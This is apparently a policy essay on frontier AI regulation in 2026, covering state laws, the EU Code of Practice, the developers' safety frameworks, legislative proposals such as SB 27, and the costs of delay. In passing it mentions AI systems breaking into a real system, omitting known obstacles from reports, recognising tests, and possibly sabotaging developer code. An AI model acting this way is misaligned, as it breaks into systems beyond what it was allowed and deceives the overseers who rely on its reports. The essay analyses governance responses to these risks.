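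Defenders of the approach reply that legislators need to see developers' promises before they can tighten them. Once every large developer has to publish its framework, an official can compare the documents, find that three companies test for a risk and two don't, and make the test compulsory. SB 53 grew out of voluntary practices in this way. Scott Wiener, its author, told KQED that he considered the law meaningful but the work unfinished.

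This reply gained support in August, when OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test models, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but thought they might also be necessary. The $500 million revenue threshold could spare most small firms the cost of complying.

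Yet publication does not by itself tighten the rules. The gap that exempted the Hugging Face attack from mandatory reporting was visible in SB 53 when Newsom signed it, but the gap got onto the agenda only after an attack on another company. If legislators revisit the rules only after an incident, developers can benefit from vague wording for years.

Two fairly small changes would reduce the reward for vagueness in the meantime. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly. Legislators could also require that a weaker framework apply only to models whose training begins after its publication. A developer could still correct a bad rule in its framework, but the change would not apply to the model it was about to release.

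Neither change would fix a promise that is clear but far too weak. The law has to set its own minimum to fix that, at least for risks that developers already know how to measure. A required success rate against a named set of attacks would soon be out of date, so a regulator would need the power to revise it every few months. That is a much larger job than collecting documents, and California has not yet assigned it to anyone.

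## What a developer must do when a test goes badly

Testing and reporting make a model safer only if a bad result can change what the developer does next. Suppose a developer has decided in advance to add safeguards if its new model solves at least 40% of a set of laboratory problems, and the model solves 100 out of 200. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 57%, so chance is unlikely to explain why the score exceeded the threshold. If the developer would have released the model on the same day with the same filters whatever the score, the test informs readers of the report but doesn't make the release any safer.

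### From disclosure to withdrawal

A developer can respond to such a result in several ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Response | What it achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the result | Customers and officials can take precautions | OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 left out known obstacles more often than its predecessor |
| Add safeguards | Misuse becomes harder, if the safeguards hold | Anthropic widened the margin on Opus 5.5's cyber filters |
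| Restrict access | Fewer people can misuse the model | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations |
| Delay | Staff and outsiders get time to fix or prepare | Anthropic postponed training its next model |
| Stop training | The more dangerous model never exists | OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for this at its highest threshold |
| Withdraw the model | Access through the developer ends | Anthropic pulled Fable and Mythos in June 2026 |

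The first three examples followed from the developers' own tests, but the delay and the withdrawal had other causes. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, and lists it among Anthropic's voluntary steps to slow development. Anthropic withdrew the two models because of the federal export control directive of 12 June.

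The right response to a bad test result depends on the danger. Filters on the public product can reduce the risk that a novice gets help making a virus, but they don't stop a model from sabotaging its developer's code during internal use. To address that risk, the developer has to limit the model's permissions or stop using it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so its last real chance to act on a bad result is before release.

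### What the laws require

None of the three state laws sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop. A large developer must set its own thresholds and safeguards in writing, review them when deciding whether to release a model, and follow them. In the example, a company that promised in its framework to add stronger filters at 40% must add them, but a company that made a vaguer promise could release the model unchanged.

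Legislators had tried a firmer rule in California's vetoed SB 1047 and in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Both would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York dropped the ban when it amended its law to resemble California's SB 53. Ziosi presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and on that view it made sense not to ban releases above a given level of risk until officials knew more about where to set that level.

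As of December 2026, developers in the United States don't need official approval before a release. California's law doesn't require it, and neither do the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January. The June executive order only invites companies to give the government early access, according to CSIS. The federal government can still block access, as its export control directive showed, but it doesn't have to base such an order on a published threshold or test result.

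The EU Code of Practice is stricter. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It must set the criteria for that judgment in advance as measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests understate the danger or safeguards fail. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must act, and the possible measures listed in the Code include restricting, withdrawing and recalling the model.

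The developer with the score of 50% would therefore have to show that its new filters reduce the remaining risk to a level it had already defined as acceptable. The Code's main weakness is that the developer chooses that level itself. But the AI Office can dispute the choice, and under Article 93 of the EU AI Act the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request can face a fine. The EU therefore already has a public power over releases, although the Commission would normally use it after a model is on the market.

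### What the developers' own frameworks promise

Since both American law and the EU Code build on companies' own criteria, the wording of those criteria matters a great deal.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet that standard. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 "Critical" for cybersecurity and released it with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. That may have been the right decision, but it shows that a "Critical" rating does not necessarily keep OpenAI from releasing a model.

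When a model reaches a critical capability level, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. A governance body inside the company must find the argument adequate before general release. The procedure resembles the EU's, but it does not require anyone outside Google to accept the argument.

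Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The 2.x versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to hold back a model, and if necessary stop training it, when the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that general commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace. The new version still commits Anthropic to delay if the company leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

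All three companies also take their competitors' conduct into account. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Versions 2.x of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, which also required the company to press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind warns that its measures do much less good if other developers don't adopt them, and treats some of them as recommendations for the whole field.

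The case for letting a company lower its safeguards because of a competitor's release is fairly strong when only one company does it. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding the same help achieves little. But the risks add up when several companies reason this way. Suppose one careless release creates a 2% yearly chance of a serious attack, and each further release like it adds half a percentage point. Four more developers could each call their own contribution small compared with the existing danger, but together they would double it to 4%. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in its review of 2025 that its researchers identified concerns with frameworks that contain such clauses. The clauses also give the least careful developer considerable influence over everyone else's standards, which is a reason to set a minimum by law.

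### Anthropic's three proposals

Anthropic published three different ideas of what that law should be in about six months, one of them involuntarily.

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough" after Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the president's executive order to go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The accompanying proposal would let the government block risky models. The Decoder adds that developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator, and that a rating and assignment system would keep them from seeking out a lenient one.

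A confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October, and safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the leaked bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk.

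That standard is very hard for a test result to meet. A score of 50% on laboratory problems may show that a model can help someone make a virus. To prove that a catastrophe is imminent, the government would presumably also need evidence that someone was likely to use the model this way soon. It would have to find that evidence while knowing less about the model than the developer does, possibly within the few days between the last test and the launch. But an administration could use a looser power to punish a company it dislikes, and requiring a court hearing makes that harder. A middle course would let officials impose a short, fixed delay based on a test result and require a court's approval for a longer one.

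Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), moved back towards stronger government powers. It lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The plan would let the government block risky training, which would address a danger that begins before release.

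The speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human direction. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. If a company produced a new generation every 90 days, and each depended entirely on help from the last, it would complete about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would cut that to 3.5, a 60-day wait to 2.4 and a 90-day wait to two. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

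The wait would also give people time to find problems before a flawed model shaped its successor, though how much it helped would depend on how they used that time. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system, so even a 90-day wait would not have been enough unless someone had read the transcripts.

Some critics consider the plan far too weak. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which is longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build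 powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is over how long it will take to learn to align much more capable systems. Waiting a few months would help a lot if careful work can solve the problem in a year or two, but would make almost no difference if it takes a decade.

### Microsoft's plan and California's SB 27

Microsoft wants compulsory government tests before release, and it wants legislators to decide in advance what officials may do after a test. Officials would first demand information, more tests, safeguards or conditions on use. If that was not enough, they could restrict the developer's access to computing power or put the technology under stronger public control. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to a full set of consequences in order of strength. But the executive summary does not say which test results would justify each step. If a law required the test without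 specifying this, the developer would have a result to publish but no obligation to act on it.

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, takes a different approach. Its main limits apply whatever the tests find. They cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained a model with over 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027:

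- The company could use only a certain percentage of its computing power for frontier research and development.
- For a certain period after a model's weights last changed, the company could train it, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to speed up frontier research.

SB 27 leaves both the percentage and the period blank. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could add other limits on the pace of progress and set a minimum share of computing power for safety. White reports that the office could also limit the deployment of frontier models, and that developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide their computing power. A bad test result could matter through these powers and reports.

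The many examples of misleading tests make a rule that doesn't depend on test results attractive. The waiting period applies even if a model recognises that it is being tested, and a company gains nothing by testing carelessly. But the company has to wait as long to release a harmless model as a dangerous one.

A percentage cap also loses force as a company adds computing power, unless officials keep lowering it. If a company now uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power for research, a 40% cap cuts that to 40, which would slow research sharply at first. Once the company has expanded to 150 units, the same cap allows 60 again.

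Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so their criticisms deserve attention. Models below 10^25 operations are exempt from both limits, and better methods may already let a new small model outperform the larger, older ones a company would be limited to during the wait. Customers could use the newest model for AI research immediately, so a developer might get the benefit through start-ups. Independent checks of the monthly reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might, quite optimistically, provide about a year of extra time.

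| Measure | What triggers it | Who decides | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | The developer's own threshold | Developer | The release goes ahead |
| EU Code and AI Act | Risk above the signatory's own criteria | Developer; the Commission can intervene | The release goes ahead if the developer judges the risk acceptable |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | The release goes ahead |
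| Amodei's November plan | A much stronger model, or risky training | The law sets the wait; the government can block training | Use in AI research waits |
| Microsoft's plan | A model at the frontier | Government testers, with powers set in advance | The release waits for the test |
| SB 27 | Size of the company and the model | The law; the emergency office can add limits | Use in AI research waits |

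The state sponsors of SB 27 include the attorney general. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, though he writes that he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it poorly or too aggressively. He reports mixed feelings at OpenAI, where one well-known employee supports parts of the bill but worries about caps set as a fraction of computing power. SB 11, introduced at the same time, would impose an outright moratorium.

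### Who would gain from stricter rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The charge is that large companies shape rules to suit themselves, usually by supporting requirements that they can afford and their competitors can't. Anthropic and OpenAI already employ people to test models, write reports and deal with officials, while a newcomer would have to hire such people before earning any money.

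Companies' own proposals offer some evidence for this suspicion. OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal described the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. A federal law that settled the override first could remove state duties long before anything replaced them. Anthropic's leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws, though the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

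Mowshowitz replies that the California bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier companies. This is largely right for SB 27. A start-up with $50 million to spend could use a new model for research on the first day, while the company that made it had to wait. Requirements that begin at a low threshold, or that apply to every developer wanting to sell a model, would be much easier to use against newcomers. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei's November announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to cost Anthropic much, which is consistent with regulatory capture but also with a 14-day wait being a minor inconvenience.

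Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint. A company that hosts its model can release it, watch what happens and tighten the filters later, so officials can reasonably allow the release despite some uncertainty. For open weights, officials would have to resolve every doubt before release. A careful regulator would have good reasons to hold these models to a stricter standard, and might allow very few of them. Researchers, small firms and countries without frontier developers would then depend more on a handful of companies. If officials could block models only over specific dangers, such as biological weapons, they would be unable to block most open models.

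### State laws and federal override

Three states have enacted laws on frontier safety, and these are similar enough for one compliance team to handle. Opponents of state regulation warn of a patchwork in which a company has to satisfy dozens of different laws. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a law firm's review, counted more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures this year, after 150 became law in 2025, but few of them concern frontier models. The 276 enacted bills in a count by the Institute for Family Studies include state budgets that pay for AI research and bans on AI-generated child abuse material.

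The two leading California bills would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, and SB 27 would impose limits that no other state has. A company can hardly run its research at a different speed in California than elsewhere, so one state would in effect set the speed of research for the whole country. This is a better argument for federal law than the number of bills, and it will get stronger if California passes the bills.

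The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws in several ways. In 2025, Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on them. That December, an executive order created a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers too strict. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state laws it considered burdensome, according to CSIS. Illinois still passed SB 315, with support from both Republicans and Democrats.

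The important question about an override is what federal rules would replace the state ones. Anthropic's June proposal would have let federal law override state rules only if it was at least as strict. In passages of the November essay quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei went further and argued that a federal bill should be mainly a floor, leaving states free to do more in most areas. He also opposed letting companies escape liability by complying with it. A floor would keep a weak federal law from cancelling a stronger state one, but it wouldn't give companies the single set of rules they want most. Congress could reasonably give only the federal government the power to stop training or block a release, because it has the classified information to use that power well. States as well as the federal government could then set rules on testing,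 reporting and incidents.

### What delays cost

When a useful model arrives late, hospitals and software firms can't use it to find flaws in their systems, and customers may stay with an older model that is less safe. The best evidence on how often rules cause delays is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

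Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law, and especially rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any of the cases. They based these judgements on public sources, and a company may prefer to blame regulation for a product that wasn't ready.

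The delays seldom kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, but software developers there could use the model from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier to European access, since export controls led Anthropic to pull Fable and Mythos.

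John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider the risk of delays when they design AI rules. That is sensible advice, but the study can't show how long a safety review would take. Its data end before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, and none of the delays it describes came from a government deciding whether a model was safe enough. The proposals would also delay different things. Amodei's and SB 27's waiting periods would mostly delay a company's own research while customers used the model, whereas Microsoft's compulsory test would delay customers' access to it.

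If officials had a 30-day deadline to test a model, and the developer could release it unless they objected by then, no company would have to wait indefinitely for an understaffed agency. But the rule would also allow the release of a dangerous model if the agency ran out of time, so officials would need to be able to extend the deadline once if an early result looked bad.
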